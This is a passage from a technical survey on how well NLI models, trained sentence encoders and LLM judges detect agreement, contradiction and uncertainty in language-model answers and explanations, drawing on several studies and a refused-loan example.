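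The vectors inside a language model have a similar weakness. Hoche and colleagues found 491 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer that ended in the same four words. The model's final vectors for the two answers in a pair had an average similarity of 0.87.

Yet sentence vectors can work well when the answers are short. Raveendran and colleagues sampled ten brief answers to each question, encoded each answer together with the question, and clustered the vectors instead of using an NLI model. They chose one answer to represent each cluster and limited the average distance of the others from it. Across four language models and five question sets, their method had the best AUROC, or tied for it, in 15 of the 20 combinations.

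Two things may explain why this works despite the similarity of 0.91. Brief answers leave little room for differences in length. And a similarity of 0.91 need not put two answers in the same cluster. It corresponds to a distance of 0.42 between vectors of length 1. In a cluster of two, the average distance from the representative would be 0.21, because the representative's distance from itself is 0. The limits that Raveendran and colleagues selected averaged between 0.11 and 0.23, depending on the language model, so most of them would keep such a pair apart. (They used a different encoder, so its similarities may differ too.)

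The improvement over NLI clustering was often small. For Falcon-7B on TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.796, compared with 0.791 for semantic entropy, with a reported standard deviation of 0.02 for both. Raveendran and colleagues also used correctness labels to tune two clustering settings for each combination of model and question set, which may explain some of the improvement. On arithmetic word problems, their method was best for only one of the four models.

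With explanations, a tight limit on distance would probably separate A from B, because B is longer. A loose limit might put "the income is high enough" and "the income is not high enough" in the same cluster. With an ordinary encoder, there may be no limit that avoids both errors.

### Training an encoder to ignore the rest

The remedy that Hoche and colleagues propose is to train an encoder to compare only the fact that answers the question. The training goes like this:

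1. Sample ten answers to each of 3,160 questions from Llama-3.1-8B, and have a second language model label each answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with a reference.
2. Keep the 1,720 questions with at least two correct answers and one incorrect answer.
3. For each question, draw two correct answers, $a$ and $p$, and one incorrect answer, $n$. Put the question in front of each.
4. Encode the three texts separately, and adjust the encoder to reduce the loss

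$$L = \max\bigl(0,\; s(a,n) - s(a,p) + 0.2\bigr),$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity.

Suppose the two correct answers have a similarity of 0.8, and the incorrect one has a similarity of 0.9 to $a$. The loss is 0.9 − 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.3, so training will push the incorrect answer away and pull the correct ones together. If the correct answers' similarity stayed at 0.8, the loss would be 0 once the incorrect answer's similarity fell to 0.6 or below.

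Correct answers differ in length, wording and side details, while an incorrect answer to the same question often shares their topic and much of their phrasing, so the encoder can reduce the loss only by giving weight to the part that makes an answer right or wrong. In 232 correct answers to TriviaQA questions, the token with the most weight fell inside the reference answer 72% of the time, compared with 3.9% for a token chosen at random. Extra detail thus loses most of its influence on the comparison.

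Hoche and colleagues tested the encoder on six other language models, three of them with images, and six other question sets, using three sets for each model. They put the new encoder into seven existing uncertainty scores, which improved 120 of the 126 combinations of score, model and question set. The best version had a mean AUROC of 0.76 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.68 for the strongest earlier method. The AUROC for semantic entropy rose from 0.610 to 0.726. The comparison also became about 30 times faster.

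The choice of incorrect answers in step 3 matters more than the question in the input:

| How Hoche and colleagues trained the encoder | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| No further training | 0.679 |
| Pairs of correct answers only | 0.650 |
| With incorrect examples taken from other questions | 0.705 |
| With incorrect answers to the same question | 0.759 |
| The same, but without the question in the input | 0.742 |

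These results support the claim that the operator matters, but they don't quite show that it is *the* limiting factor. Changing the aggregator from semantic entropy to a version of Kernel Language Entropy, with the same NLI model as the operator, raised the mean AUROC from 0.610 to 0.682. Replacing the NLI model as well raised it to 0.756, an increase of about the same size. Someone worried about extra detail but without training data could start with this kind of aggregator, which keeps the entailment probabilities.

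The trained encoder does not separate contradictions cleanly either. Pairs with one altered fact still had an average similarity of 0.45, just below the 0.5 threshold that Hoche and colleagues used to form clusters, so some of those pairs were probably above it. Raising the threshold to 0.7 improved the mean AUROC of count-based semantic entropy from 0.724 to 0.751, which fits this interpretation. The tests on altered facts and answer length took their questions from the same source as the training, so the figures of 0.45 and 0.80 may make the encoder look better than it is. The results on the six other question sets are better evidence.

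### The capital of Australia, with embellishments

*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) describes a system that passes difficult questions from a small language model to a larger one. The system samples the small model ten times and uses semantic entropy to decide whether the answer is reliable. When the question was the capital of Australia, nearly all the samples agreed on Canberra, but several added invented details, such as a wrong region or made-up statistics. These details made mutual entailment fail between the samples, so the entropy reached 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same score that ten different cities would have given.

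Their first attempt to help the NLI model with short answers was to put each one in a template with the question. This lowered the entailment probabilities, even for nearly identical answers, so they turned the template off. They suggest that such templates were too unlike the model's training data. Hoche and colleagues, by contrast, got slightly better results with the question than without it, but they had trained their encoder on inputs in that form. A researcher who adds the question to an ordinary NLI model should probably check a few paraphrases first. (Pishehvar and colleagues report both problems in a debugging log, without measuring how often they occurred.)

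They settled on extracting a short final answer from each sample and comparing only those answers. For arithmetic, the software extracts a number, and for other questions it takes the last sentence. On 250 school mathematics problems, the resulting entropy detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.871. They do not report a score without extraction, so it is unclear how much extraction contributed to this result.

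Extraction can also discard the answer. One response to a question about George Rankin's occupation first stated that he was a politician, then described his years in parliament. The software extracted only the last sentence, which did not contain the answer, and marked the response wrong. When Pishehvar and colleagues graded the full responses instead, the larger model's accuracy in a small trial rose from 12% to 28%.

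Ignoring the embellishments makes sense only because the goal is to check whether "Canberra" is right. The invented details were also errors, and the variation among them was a sign that the model was making things up. A researcher studying explanations may want to find this. If the bank's model always gives low income as a reason but adds a different invented debt each time, the applicant has a serious complaint about the debts, which extraction would remove.

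### Decisions with several true reasons

Extracting the decision would reduce all four loan explanations to "refused" and make the entropy 0. Extracting a main reason would keep more of each explanation, but it could hide a contradiction. D's main reason is the short credit history, so this would drop its claim that the income is high enough, which contradicts A. The last-sentence rule would be even worse. If B gave its two claims in separate sentences, the rule would keep only the job changes, and B would seem unrelated to A.

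Hoche and colleagues acknowledge that the trained encoder depends on the assumption that all correct answers to a question have the same meaning. This is reasonable for a question about the capital of France, but "Why did the bank refuse the loan?" can have several correct answers. If the income is too low and the credit history is too short, A and C are both correct, so the training would treat them as equivalent and pull them together. A model that alternated between the two reasons would therefore appear consistent.

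Using a single reference reason doesn't solve this, because the method needs one right answer per question, and questions that ask for an explanation often don't have just one. If the reference is low income, C counts as incorrect, and training pushes it away from A just as it would push away an invented reason. D is even harder to label, because it gives one true reason and makes one false claim.

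Narrower questions might help. "Was the applicant's income high enough?" has one right answer, and comparing the explanations on this point alone would group A with B and separate both from D. B's remark about changing jobs would no longer affect the result and could have its own question. Farquhar and colleagues generated questions from claims in a similar way for biographies, so most of the tools exist. But C doesn't mention income, so the researcher would have to record the omission and then decide whether it counts as disagreement.

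## Errors of NLI models on long explanations with many claims

All three rules assume that the NLI model's labels are correct. This is risky with long explanations, because a label can be wrong in more ways. A missed contradiction makes the bank's model look more consistent than it is, and a false one makes it look less consistent.

### Text beyond the input limit

BERT and many of its successors accept at most 512 tokens, which in NLI must include the premise, the hypothesis and the markers between them. *Domain-specific information retrieval* (2026) describes truncation, which keeps only the first 512 tokens, as the simplest and most common way to handle longer input. Short rationales like those in PRIMEAPE fit within the limit, but two of the 300-word biographies from the tests of LUQ would together exceed it.

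Suppose that two explanations of the refused loan have 300 tokens each. The first ends by stating that the income is too low, and the second ends by stating that it is high enough. With BERT's three markers, the sequence has 603 tokens, so the software has to drop 91 to fit BERT's limit of 512. If it cuts the end of the sequence, the second explanation loses its sentence about income. If it trims the ends of both explanations, both lose that sentence. Either way, the input no longer contains the contradiction, and the model still returns its usual three probabilities, with no sign that text was missing.

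Truncation can also create entailment. If the software cuts an unsupported claim from the end of the hypothesis, the remaining claims may all follow from the premise. Cutting the premise can destroy entailment by removing the sentence that supported the hypothesis. Mutual entailment can therefore fail just because the software cut different text in the two directions.

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, split long answers by Microsoft Copilot into claims and used an NLI model to check whether each claim followed from the answer. The premise contained the question, the source sentence and its surrounding context, and the input often exceeded the model's 512-token limit. The model also struggled with claims that combined information from several parts of the context, which a higher limit alone would probably not fix.

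A model may also make errors on explanations that fit within its input limit. Chen and Zhou (2025), in *Quality over Quantity*, trained a Chinese BERT model on NLI with a maximum of 128 tokens per input. A model trained this way may accept 400 tokens, but its NLI training included no inputs that long.

### One label for several relations

Suppose one explanation gives four reasons for the refusal: the income is too low, the applicant changed jobs twice, the credit history is too short, and the existing debts are too high. A second explanation repeats the first three but says the debts are manageable. A perfect NLI model would label the pair a contradiction, since one contradictory claim is enough. It would give the same label to A and D, which have no claim in common.

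A real NLI model may miss the contradiction because the shared claims can raise the probability of entailment at the expense of contradiction. If the model returns 0.55 for entailment, 0.05 for neutral and 0.40 for contradiction, the pair counts as entailment despite the conflict over debts. Two explanations that make one ambiguous claim each could produce the same three numbers, so a researcher can't infer from them that the pair contains a mixture of agreement and contradiction.

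Srikanth and Rudinger measured how well a model's label for a premise-hypothesis pair agrees with its labels for the individual claims in the hypothesis. They took 1,000 pairs from the SNLI test set and had a language model split each hypothesis into single claims. In one pair, the premise describes a father and daughter riding a lawn mower down a street, and the hypothesis is that two men cut grass by hand. The premise entails four of the six resulting claims, including that there are two people, and contradicts the other two, that both people are men and that they work by hand.

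Six language models then labelled each whole pair, and each model also labelled every claim it accepted as following from the hypothesis. A model was inconsistent if its labels broke the rules for combining them, for instance if it labelled the whole pair entailment but one of the claims neutral.

| Model | Accuracy on whole pairs | Whole label consistent with the parts | Accuracy of labels composed from the parts |
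|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 89.8% | 84.0% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 88.5% | 87.9% | 81.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.7% | 84.2% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.2% | 81.2% | 82.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84.2% | 80.9% | 78.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.1% | 74.4% | 74.9% |

The models were inconsistent on 12% to 26% of the pairs, even though SNLI hypotheses are short captions. An explanation with ten claims gives them more chances to be inconsistent.

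Inconsistency also suggests that a label may be wrong. GPT-4o mini was inconsistent on 13% of the pairs it labelled correctly and 40% of those it labelled incorrectly. This means about 26% of its inconsistent pairs had a wrong label, compared with 7% of its consistent ones. Someone who can check only a few explanation pairs by hand could start with those where the two methods disagree.

### Overlap, negation and length

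NLI models can reach high accuracy by relying on cues that happen to go with a label in the training data. *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026) recounts a well-known early finding that a model trained on SNLI hypotheses without their premises labelled 67% of examples correctly, when guessing would give about a third. The workers who wrote the hypotheses had favoured certain words for certain labels. Having a language model write the hypotheses doesn't solve this. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a BERT model trained only on SNLI hypotheses reached 72% on SNLI and 88% on a set that GPT-4 had written.

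Word overlap is another such cue. In HANS, a test set from 2019, each hypothesis reuses the words of its premise, but in half of the pairs the premise does not entail the hypothesis. For example, "The bank sued the applicant" does not entail "the applicant sued the bank". *UNMASK* (2026) reports that an ordinary BERT-base model with 84.6% accuracy on MultiNLI got 52.4% on HANS, about the same as guessing. It got 9.5% on the non-entailed pairs that test word overlap, though this figure varied a lot between training runs. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), the baseline models labeled 94.7% of HANS pairs "entailment", so their accuracy cannot have been much above 50%.

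BERT-base is a small, old model, and larger ones probably do better, but the word-overlap cue is still present in new data. In *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, a rule that looked only at word overlap correctly guessed 57% of the labels before filtering and 40% on the hard version. Overlap matters a great deal here because repeated explanations of one decision share most of their words. The two four-claim explanations above differ only in how they describe the debts, and a bias towards entailment would hide that difference.

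HANS has only two labels, and *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) counts both neutral and contradiction as "non-entailment" when testing on it. A poor score on HANS therefore doesn't show how many of the false entailments were contradictions.

Negation pushes the label towards contradiction. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that the words most typical of contradiction in a hypothesis-only model were "not", "nobody", "no" and "never". Explanations of refusals contain many such words. "The applicant does not earn enough" means the same as A, but the "not" favours contradiction. The training data do little to correct this, because NLI corpora contain few negations, and deleting them often leaves the label unchanged (*Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, 2025).

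In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) tested how seven mid-sized open language models handle negation. The models received one or three simple statements, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", and then had to classify a claim as necessarily true, necessarily false or impossible to determine. Three of the models, including Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini, exceeded 85% accuracy on every test. The other four scored below 60% when the statement and the claim described different events, so they often gave a definite answer where none was possible.

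The version with three statements is closest to an explanation with several claims. One statement describes the same event as the claim and the other two are irrelevant, so adding or removing a "not" in an irrelevant one should not change the model's answer. It changed the answer in 1.1% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 7.9% for Phi-4 Mini. These sentences were as simple as possible, and an explanation with ten claims has nine that are irrelevant to any given point.

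Hypothesis length is a weaker cue. Chen and Zhou counted tokens in CMNLI, a Chinese dataset that draws partly on MultiNLI. Neutral hypotheses averaged 18.3 tokens, entailed ones 17.1 and contradictory ones 16.1. Each label covers about a third of the dataset, but their figures imply that among hypotheses of more than 30 tokens, about 41% are neutral and only 24% are contradictions. In OCNLI, which uses only original Chinese material, neutral hypotheses are longer by about one token. Chen and Zhou suggest that writers need extra qualifications to keep a statement neutral. They did not test whether models use this cue, but a model that did would be slightly less likely to find contradictions in long explanations.

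### Reported speech, plans and concessions

In *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026) had two language models list everything that 30 short texts stated or implied. People then judged whether each item was stated, could be deduced, or was wrong. Finally, a DeBERTa model trained on MultiNLI labelled each item, with the original text as the premise.

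Of the items that people considered stated, the NLI model correctly labelled 85% to 97% as entailed. But it also labelled many of the wrong items as entailed. On the two sets of texts, it did this for 64% and 86% of the wrong items from GPT-4o mini, and for 18% and 0% of those from Mistral Large 2. Each set had only 15 texts, so these percentages are based on few items, and the individual mistakes are more informative.

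In one text, Robin says she loves an outfit because she knows Kai wants her to like it. The NLI model gave a high entailment probability to the statement that Robin loves the outfit. When a text described a sales associate accusing a girl of stealing, the model inferred that the girl steals. When another described a man anticipating cold weather on a trip, it inferred that he experienced cold weather.

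People often make the same inference from reported speech. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes an earlier test with 1,500 sentence pairs and 137 verbs, in which both people and BERT tended to take the reported content as true. But this inference can produce false contradictions between explanations. "The applicant claims that the income is high enough" is compatible with A, since the claim may be false. An NLI model that ignores "claims" will probably label the two contradictory.

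The last of these errors involves concessions. One text begins "Even though she had homework to do that night" and goes on to say that Jesse helped Skylar study. The NLI model assigned a high probability that this text contradicts the statement that Jesse had homework to do. De Santis and colleagues suspect that the model read "even though" as denying the first clause. This error is worrying because explanations often weigh one consideration against another. For example, D could be worded as "Even though the income is high enough, the credit history is too short." If the model treats the first clause as denied, it will miss the contradiction with A.

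### Errors that splitting adds

Splitting explanations into claims keeps each input short and gives every claim its own label, but it also takes sentences out of context, so pronouns lose their referents. In one example from Metropolitansky and Larson, the premise was only the source sentence, "However, it was not implemented until 1998," and the hypothesis was that the programming language Plankalkül was not implemented until 1998. The NLI model labelled the pair neutral because the name appeared only in the preceding sentence.

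Metropolitansky and Larson labelled 80 claims themselves as entailed or not. The NLI model's labels differed from theirs on 32 claims when it received only the source sentence, and on 12 when it also received the question and the context. The extra context clearly helped, but it also pushed many inputs over the limit.

A pronoun that has lost its referent can also produce a false contradiction. Suppose that "it is too low" refers to the income in one explanation, and "it is high enough" refers to the deposit in another. An NLI model is likely to report a conflict because it treats both statements as describing the same event.

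The usual solution is to have a language model rewrite each claim so that it makes sense by itself. Metropolitansky and Larson compared four methods of doing this, including their own, Claimify, all using GPT-4o. In this table, the middle column is a calculation that assumes errors are independent, and the last column gives the share of the original sentences' checkable information that the claims retained.

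| Method | Claims that follow from the original text | Chance that ten claims all do | Information retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 92% | 56.1% |
| Claimify | 99.0% | 90% | 87.6% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 71% | 87.4% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 32% | 92.2% |

VeriScore's claims were the most faithful, but they left out nearly half of the information. Two explanations could therefore appear to agree because the claims on which they differ were left out. Claimify also drops unverifiable content and whole sentences whose meaning it can't determine. This makes sense for checking facts, but "the income is too low" is partly a judgement, so such a tool might remove the reason that the applicant needs.

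Splitting text into claims can also drop a restriction or the name of the person who holds a view. A method might extract the claim that John Smith supports government regulations from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles, though he may oppose regulations in other areas. "Einstein's recognition that light always travels at a constant speed" became a statement about light that no longer mentioned Einstein. Two explanations might contain the compatible claims that an income is too low for this loan and that it is high enough for a smaller one. These claims would contradict each other if splitting removed the references to the loans.

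It is also easy to lose the connections between claims when splitting a sentence. When GPT-4o split a sentence about Google, the pieces omitted that a policy on employees' time had led to the creation of Gmail. Some fragments aren't statements. The NLI model that De Santis and colleagues used gave one such fragment, "Bar is at", a high entailment probability, apparently because its words matched the text.

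### How small errors accumulate

Even a good NLI model makes some errors, and an explanation with many claims multiplies them. If the model judges each of ten claims correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is

$$0.95^{10} = 0.60.$$

Results on the 80 claims in the study by Metropolitansky and Larson suggest that 95% accuracy is optimistic. An LLM judge disagreed with the two researchers on five of the claims, so its accuracy was about 94%, and it would get ten such judgements all right 52% of the time. The NLI model with full context was right on 85% of the claims, so it would get all ten right 20% of the time.

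False contradictions accumulate faster, because every claim in one explanation meets every claim in the other. Ten claims on each side make 100 claim pairs. With a false-contradiction rate of only 1% per claim pair, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} = 0.63.$$

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 explanation pairs of this size, and 50 of them contain a real contradiction. Of the other 950, about 600 will raise a false alarm. Even if the model finds every real contradiction, only about one in thirteen flagged pairs will contain one. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5%, the error rate per claim pair would have to be about 0.05%. False alarms are much less common with short explanations. With three claims on each side, there are nine claim pairs, and the chance of a false alarm at the original error rate is 9%.

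Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If one claim has confusing wording, the model may get all ten of its comparisons wrong. The errors would then cluster in fewer explanation pairs, so fewer than 63% of pairs would have a false alarm, although the average would still be one per pair. In the first example, the chance that all ten judgements are right could be anywhere from 50% to 95%, depending on how the errors cluster.

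Averaging over claims is less fragile than letting one contradiction decide the result. One wrong label in ten shifts support by 0.1. But false matches also accumulate, because support uses the best match. If an unrelated claim has a 1% chance of being mistaken for entailment, ten of them give about a 10% chance of false support. Two unrelated explanations would then score about 0.1 instead of 0.

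Accumulation may also explain why Srikanth and Rudinger found that splitting lowered accuracy. For all six models, the labels composed from single claims were 2.3 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the labels for whole pairs. Srikanth and Rudinger also suggest that isolated claims may be harder to judge. SNLI hypotheses are short enough for a model to handle whole, so splitting them had little benefit, but it could help more with explanations of several hundred words.

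### Splitting, longer inputs and LLM judges

Each of the obvious remedies exchanges some errors for others:

| Remedy | Errors it removes | Errors it adds or leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting into claims | Truncation; several relations under one label | Lost referents and restrictions; missing or distorted claims; more false alarms |
| NLI model with a higher input limit | Truncation | Still one label per pair; still misled by overlap and negation; inputs unlike its training data |
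| LLM judge that reads both explanations | Most truncation; many lost referents | Use of outside knowledge; unjustified inferences; still misled by negation and reported speech |

The case for long-input NLI models is mostly theoretical. In *Beyond Token Limits* (2025), raising the input limit of Longformer, a model designed for long documents, from 512 to 1,024 or 2,048 tokens made no significant difference to how well it identified a text's policy topic. A larger model not designed for long documents performed best. But a document's topic is often clear from its opening, while a contradiction can be in the last sentence, so a higher limit should matter more for NLI. A long-input NLI model would also need longer training pairs than the standard datasets provide.

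An LLM judge made the fewest errors in Metropolitansky and Larson's comparison, five in 80, but the sample was small and they wrote the judge's prompt themselves. In two cases, the judge missed an entailment because the information was spread over several sentences. In the other three, it accepted claims that went beyond the text. For example, the text mentioned the Curiosity rover, and the judge accepted the claim that it was *NASA's* Curiosity rover, which is true but not in the text. A judge that knows how banks work might similarly use that knowledge to fill gaps in an explanation, and find agreement that the texts don't support.

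Judges share some weaknesses with NLI models. The language models that De Santis and colleagues tested also treated the accusation of stealing as a fact. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), open and commercial models changed their answer in only 29% to 63% of cases when the prompt was negated. The study tested how models generate answers, so it doesn't show how often a judge would misread a negation in an explanation. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current judge would probably make fewer mistakes of every kind.

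Combining the remedies seems sensible. Most of the 100 pairs in the example contain unrelated claims, such as one about income and one about credit history, and these can only produce false alarms. If a researcher matches the claims by subject and compares only the ten matching pairs, the chance of a false alarm falls from 63% to 10%. An LLM judge can then read the few flagged pairs in their original context, which should catch many of the errors caused by lost referents. But the judge never sees contradictions that the matching or the NLI model missed, so it would be worth also giving it a random sample of unflagged pairs.

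## How well entailment scores match human judgement

Measuring how often entailment scores are wrong about real explanations requires people to judge the same explanations, which few researchers have had them do. The closest test is PRIMEAPE, a study by Mikhailov and colleagues in which people and twelve language models explained their preferences between the same pairs of responses.

### Support, contradiction and coverage for twelve models

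The study has 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. For every pair, one annotator wrote two or three sentences on each of five criteria, which makes 11,025 human rationales. A multilingual DeBERTa model then compared these with the models' rationales. The scores are average probabilities over six of the languages (the seventh, Yoruba, caused problems). These seven models include the highest and lowest value of each score:

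| Model | Verdicts that match the annotator's | Support | Contradiction | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.8% | 22.6% | 12.5% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 20.8% | 9.6% | 30.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.0% | 16.8% | 9.6% | 39.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.1% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 32.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 46.2% | 22.6% | 7.4% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.7% | 17.9% | 9.2% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.8% | 13.1% | 8.5% | 25.1% |

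(The first column comes from a run without rationales and covers all seven languages.)

Across the twelve models, support was between 13% and 23%, contradiction between 7% and 13%, and coverage between 23% and 39%. Only one person explained each preference, so there is no way to calculate how well two people's explanations would support each other. Without that comparison, the low scores are not enough to conclude that the models rarely give people's reasons. If two annotators who preferred the same response would also score about 20%, the best models' explanations already match a person's as well as another person's would.

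Which model appears closest to people also depends on the score used. Gemini ties with Qwen2.5 72B for the highest support score, but it also has the highest contradiction score. One possible reason is that Gemini makes more specific claims, which a human rationale can more easily entail or contradict, but Mikhailov and colleagues did not test this.

Some indirect evidence supports coverage. Models with higher coverage tended to write rationales that implied the annotator's verdict, with a rank correlation of 0.83. But the same NLI model produced both scores, so its biases could account for part of the correlation.

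### Recovering the verdict from the explanation

Mikhailov and colleagues did compare the NLI model with people, but on an easier task. They tested whether it could tell from a rationale which response the writer preferred:

1. The rationale is the premise.
2. The NLI model scores three hypotheses in English, whatever the language of the rationale: that response A is better, that response B is better, and that they are equally good.
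3. The hypothesis with the highest entailment probability is the implied verdict.

The verdict the NLI model inferred from a human-written rationale matched the writer's own label 81% to 88% of the time in six languages, but 56% of the time in Yoruba. In Yoruba, the model often failed to distinguish response A from response B. It chose A for all 13 rationales in which the writer said response B was the best in every respect, and for all 57 in which the writer said neither response contained anything harmful.

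The Yoruba results show how unreliable labels can produce misleading scores. Yoruba had the highest average support (33.9%), average contradiction (32.1%) and coverage (37.5%) of all the languages. A researcher who looked only at support and coverage would conclude that models and people agreed best in Yoruba. Those two scores can't show whether the labels are reliable, so anyone who uses an NLI model in a new language or field should first test it on texts with known answers.

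Mikhailov and colleagues themselves read 390 of the models' English, Norwegian and Urdu rationales and recorded the preference each one expressed, without seeing the instruction or the responses. Two annotators read 135 of the rationales and agreed on 92% of those. The NLI model agreed with the annotators on 72% of the 390. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.88 between the annotators and 0.58 between the annotators and the NLI model.

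The NLI model's output differed from the annotators' judgements on 109 rationales. In 40 of these it reported a tie where the annotators saw a preference, and in 30 it swapped A and B. The annotators marked another 30 "Can't tell", a label the model could not output. Leaving those out raises the agreement to 78%, which is a fairer figure for the model but still well below the agreement between two people.

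The NLI model's agreement with the annotators varied with the model that wrote the rationales, from 54% for Qwen3-32B to 95% for Gemini, though there were only 24 to 39 rationales per model. A bank that used one NLI model to compare two models might therefore partly measure which of them writes in a style that the NLI model handles well.

Some of the NLI model's errors also created a difference that human annotators did not find. The model classified 79% of rationales for correct verdicts as implying those verdicts, compared with 70% for wrong verdicts. The annotators' figures were 85% and 87%. The NLI model had also given higher contradiction scores to rationales for wrong verdicts. Similar errors could explain part of that gap, but only human labels for contradiction could settle this.

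The annotators checked only whether the NLI model recovered the verdict. Nobody compared a human rationale with a model's to judge whether one supported, covered or contradicted the other, a limitation Mikhailov and colleagues acknowledge. The 72% is therefore weak evidence that the scores in the table are accurate. Recovering a verdict is probably easier than comparing reasons, because many rationales state the verdict outright. When Mikhailov and colleagues deleted every sentence with a word such as "better" or "equally", the match between human rationales and their own labels fell from 82.7% to 71.1%, averaged equally over the three verdicts.

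### A cutoff of 0.5 on real explanations

The same test shows that a fixed threshold can fit poorly. A rationale that clearly expresses a preference should entail one of the three hypotheses, so the highest entailment probability should be well above 0.5. For human rationales in English, it reached 0.5 only 40% of the time, although the hypothesis with the highest probability was correct 87% of the time. Across the six languages, the share above 0.5 ranged from 34% in French to 57% in Hindi.

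The NLI model was therefore good at *ranking* the hypotheses, but its probabilities were too low for the usual cutoff of 0.5. A researcher using that cutoff would have found no verdict in most of the English rationales. Support and coverage use entailment probabilities from the same model, so they may also be too low, and an average support of 20% shouldn't be read as one reason in five being supported.

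The NLI model made fewer mistakes when its highest probability was higher. In the sample of 390, it agreed with the annotators on 83.6% of the rationales when that probability was at least 0.5, and on 60.5% of the others. But across all the models' rationales in the six languages, only 44% reached 0.5. A researcher who keeps only these gets more accurate labels but loses more than half of the data, and the rationales kept may not be typical.

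Without a threshold, however, the software returns an answer even when every probability is close to zero. In one English example, Gemini preferred response B, and the NLI model gave that hypothesis a probability of 0.99. When the sentence stating the preference was deleted, all three probabilities rounded to 0.00, but the software still returned A because its probability was the highest. In the same way, two explanations of a refused loan could be labelled a contradiction because 0.004 is more than 0.003. A low threshold, chosen on a few hundred human-labelled pairs, would avoid this without discarding most of the correct answers.

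### Clusters sorted by hand

Semantic entropy depends on judging whether two texts have the same meaning, which is simpler than judging whether one supports the other. McCabe and colleagues compared automatic clusters of answers with human ones, using 131 questions with several correct answers, such as naming a piece of classical music by Beethoven. GPT-4-turbo generated the questions, and an annotator removed duplicates and any with only one correct answer. GPT-4o-mini then answered each question 100 times, and an annotator sorted the answers by meaning.

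They tried mutual entailment with an NLI model, mutual entailment with an LLM judge, and clustering by sentence vectors. The last method needs a radius, which sets how far apart two vectors can be and still count as neighbours. These are the shares of answer pairs on which each method agreed with the annotator that the two answers had the same meaning, or that they didn't:

| Method | Questions where the annotator found several meanings | Questions where the annotator found one meaning |
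|---|---|---|
| NLI model | 85% | 89% |
| LLM judge | 84% | 80% |
| Sentence vectors, radius 0.05 | 82% | 77% |
| Sentence vectors, radius 0.1 | 79% | 80% |
| Sentence vectors, radius 0.15 | 66% | 76% |

The NLI model did at least as well as the judge on this measure. But on questions with several meanings, the judge scored 0.72 and the NLI model 0.64 for normalised mutual information, which compares the two sets of clusters as a whole. McCabe and colleagues concluded that the two methods performed similarly and used the NLI model because it was cheaper.

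With sentence vectors, agreement can depend heavily on the cutoff. Raising the radius from 0.05 to 0.15 lowered agreement from 82% to 66% on questions with several meanings, but changed it by only one percentage point on the others. The best radius depends on how many meanings the sample contains, which is what the researcher is trying to find out.

Clusters can be wrong even with 89% agreement on pairs. If ten explanations have the same meaning and the NLI model puts one in a separate cluster, it is right about 36 of the 45 pairs, or 80%, but the count-based semantic entropy rises from 0 to 0.33. A researcher who treats any value above zero as a sign of inconsistency would flag this sample.

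Chejarla (2026), in *Anchor and Check*, looked at the opposite error, in which the NLI model merges texts with different meanings. The study is about deciding when software can act on a language model's answer without human review. It includes a test on short answers to quiz and search questions, in which a small DeBERTa model judged 297,463 pairs of answers and merged 9,812 of them. Chejarla checked a random sample of 200 merged pairs by hand:

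- 175 were acceptable, such as "yale" and "yale university".
- 9 were debatable.
- 16, or 8%, were clearly wrong. Ten of these paired two different names, such as "kiwano" and "kiwi".

With a sample of 200, the true share of clearly wrong merges could be from about 5% to 13%. Only one rater judged the sample. Chejarla expects that a larger NLI model would avoid most of the wrong merges.

The audit covers only the pairs that the NLI model merged, about 3% of the total. Nobody checked whether any of the remaining 287,651 pairs should have been merged. If just 1% of them should have been, the model missed nearly 2,900 merges, compared with roughly 800 wrong merges. An audit of a contradiction score would similarly overlook missed contradictions if people read only the flagged pairs.

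Chejarla also tested replacing exact matching of the answers with NLI clusters. Every agreement-based score became slightly worse at detecting wrong answers, by 1.1 to 2.6 points of AUROC. The wrong merges may be the cause, but Chejarla did not test this.

Both studies used answers of a few words. A pair such as "kiwano" and "kiwi" can differ on only one point, while two explanations of a refused loan can differ on several. Entailment scores therefore probably match human judgement less closely for explanations than they did in these studies.

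### An LLM judge and one human reader

The strongest agreement between an automatic method and a person comes from research on toxic posts. In *SMARTER*, Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé (2025) trained two open language models to label posts (as hateful, offensive or normal, for instance) and explain the label. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each explanation entailed the label, contradicted it or was neutral. One of the researchers independently judged 150 random cases and agreed with GPT-4o-mini at a kappa of 0.92. In a second comparison, between explanations and the label definitions, kappa was 0.96.

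This is much higher than the 0.58 for the NLI model in PRIMEAPE, but there are several reasons to doubt that LLM judges have nearly solved the problem.

Nghiem and colleagues compared explanations with *labels*. In one of their examples, the explanation ends by stating that the post is an example of implicit hate, and the label is "Implicit Hate", so the judge only has to check that the two match. To compare A with D or C, the judge has to find the point that both explanations address and decide whether what they say about it can both be true.

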